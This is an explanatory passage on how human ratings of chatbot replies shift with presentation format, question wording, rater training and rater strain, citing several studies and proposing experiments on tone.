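A preference measured in one format may not hold in another, even when the words are the same. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies, and converted the replies to speech using a neutral synthetic voice. After exclusions, 94 people in the United States either read or heard the replies and rated them from 1 to 100. Each reply received about nine ratings in each format.

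| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two scores when a rater named a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Increase in rating for longer replies (coefficient) | 4.92 | 3.52 |
| Reliability of the average rating | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Words more common in raters' reasons | "detail", "response" | "user", "help" |

Readers and listeners favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Noise explains part of this, since the ranking of two replies of nearly equal quality can easily change, and agreement was higher for pairs with a clear winner. But the effect of the format also varied between prompts more than chance would predict. Readers and listeners disagreed more often when a reply made sense only in light of an earlier message.

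Longer replies had an advantage that was about 40% greater when raters read them than when they listened to them. This suggests that a heuristic can depend on format, since readers can see at a glance which reply is longer, while listeners have to sit through it. The raters' reasons fit this explanation, as readers looked for detail and listeners asked whether the reply helped the person.

Tone could be even more sensitive to format because a voice conveys feeling that the words leave out. A plainly worded reply that seems cold on a screen might sound kind when heard. Raters placed the two replies different distances apart in speech and in text, and in a smaller follow-up, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of that gap, although this wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had removed distressing material and didn't vary how emotional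 the wording was, so their study doesn't show how listeners would judge muted language, but it does give a reason to test this separately in speech.

The wording of the question can also affect people's choices. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and choices moved slightly but significantly towards the route with more points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of luck, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted choices towards a different one. These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people, but they suggest that developers should test a question before assuming they know what it measures.

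Training raters had larger effects. People who learned to judge routes by a particular standard mostly followed it in the same game. In a new game, those trained to count points still did so more than untrained people. Training people to judge by regret made no difference there, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out.

These findings suggest a simple experiment on tone. Researchers could show several groups the same two replies, one calm and one more emotional, and ask each group a different question: which reply is better, which is more likely to be correct, or which they would rather receive on a bad day. If the calm reply's win rate changed a lot depending on the question, a single figure for "the preference for calm" would make little sense.

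### Raters under strain

Raters' own state of mind may also affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who work under lasting strain come to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings at once and delay practical advice. This preference would push chatbots away from muted language. They have no direct evidence that this happens, and base their case on reports from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high workloads and little support.

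Even a small effect could matter. If strain affects a fraction f of the ratings and raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by δ in those ratings, the chance across all ratings rises by f × δ. With a fifth of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split between two replies becomes 53 to 47, and later training could amplify the difference.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift hard to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work.

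Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing replies to different kinds of messages. If it is right, immediate validation should be more common in replies to messages about trauma or loneliness than in replies to neutral questions, whereas a company that just wanted a friendlier chatbot might make it warmer everywhere. More validation in the distressing conversations wouldn't prove that strained raters caused it, because a company could also have asked for extra sympathy there. The most direct test would check whether the same rater's choices change as they see more distressing material, but only the companies that employ raters have the records to do this.

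Calling even a clear change a bias assumes that raters judge better when they are calm. This is plausible for a question about boiler pressure, but less obvious for a message from someone in distress, because a rater who is also struggling may better understand what that person needs to hear.
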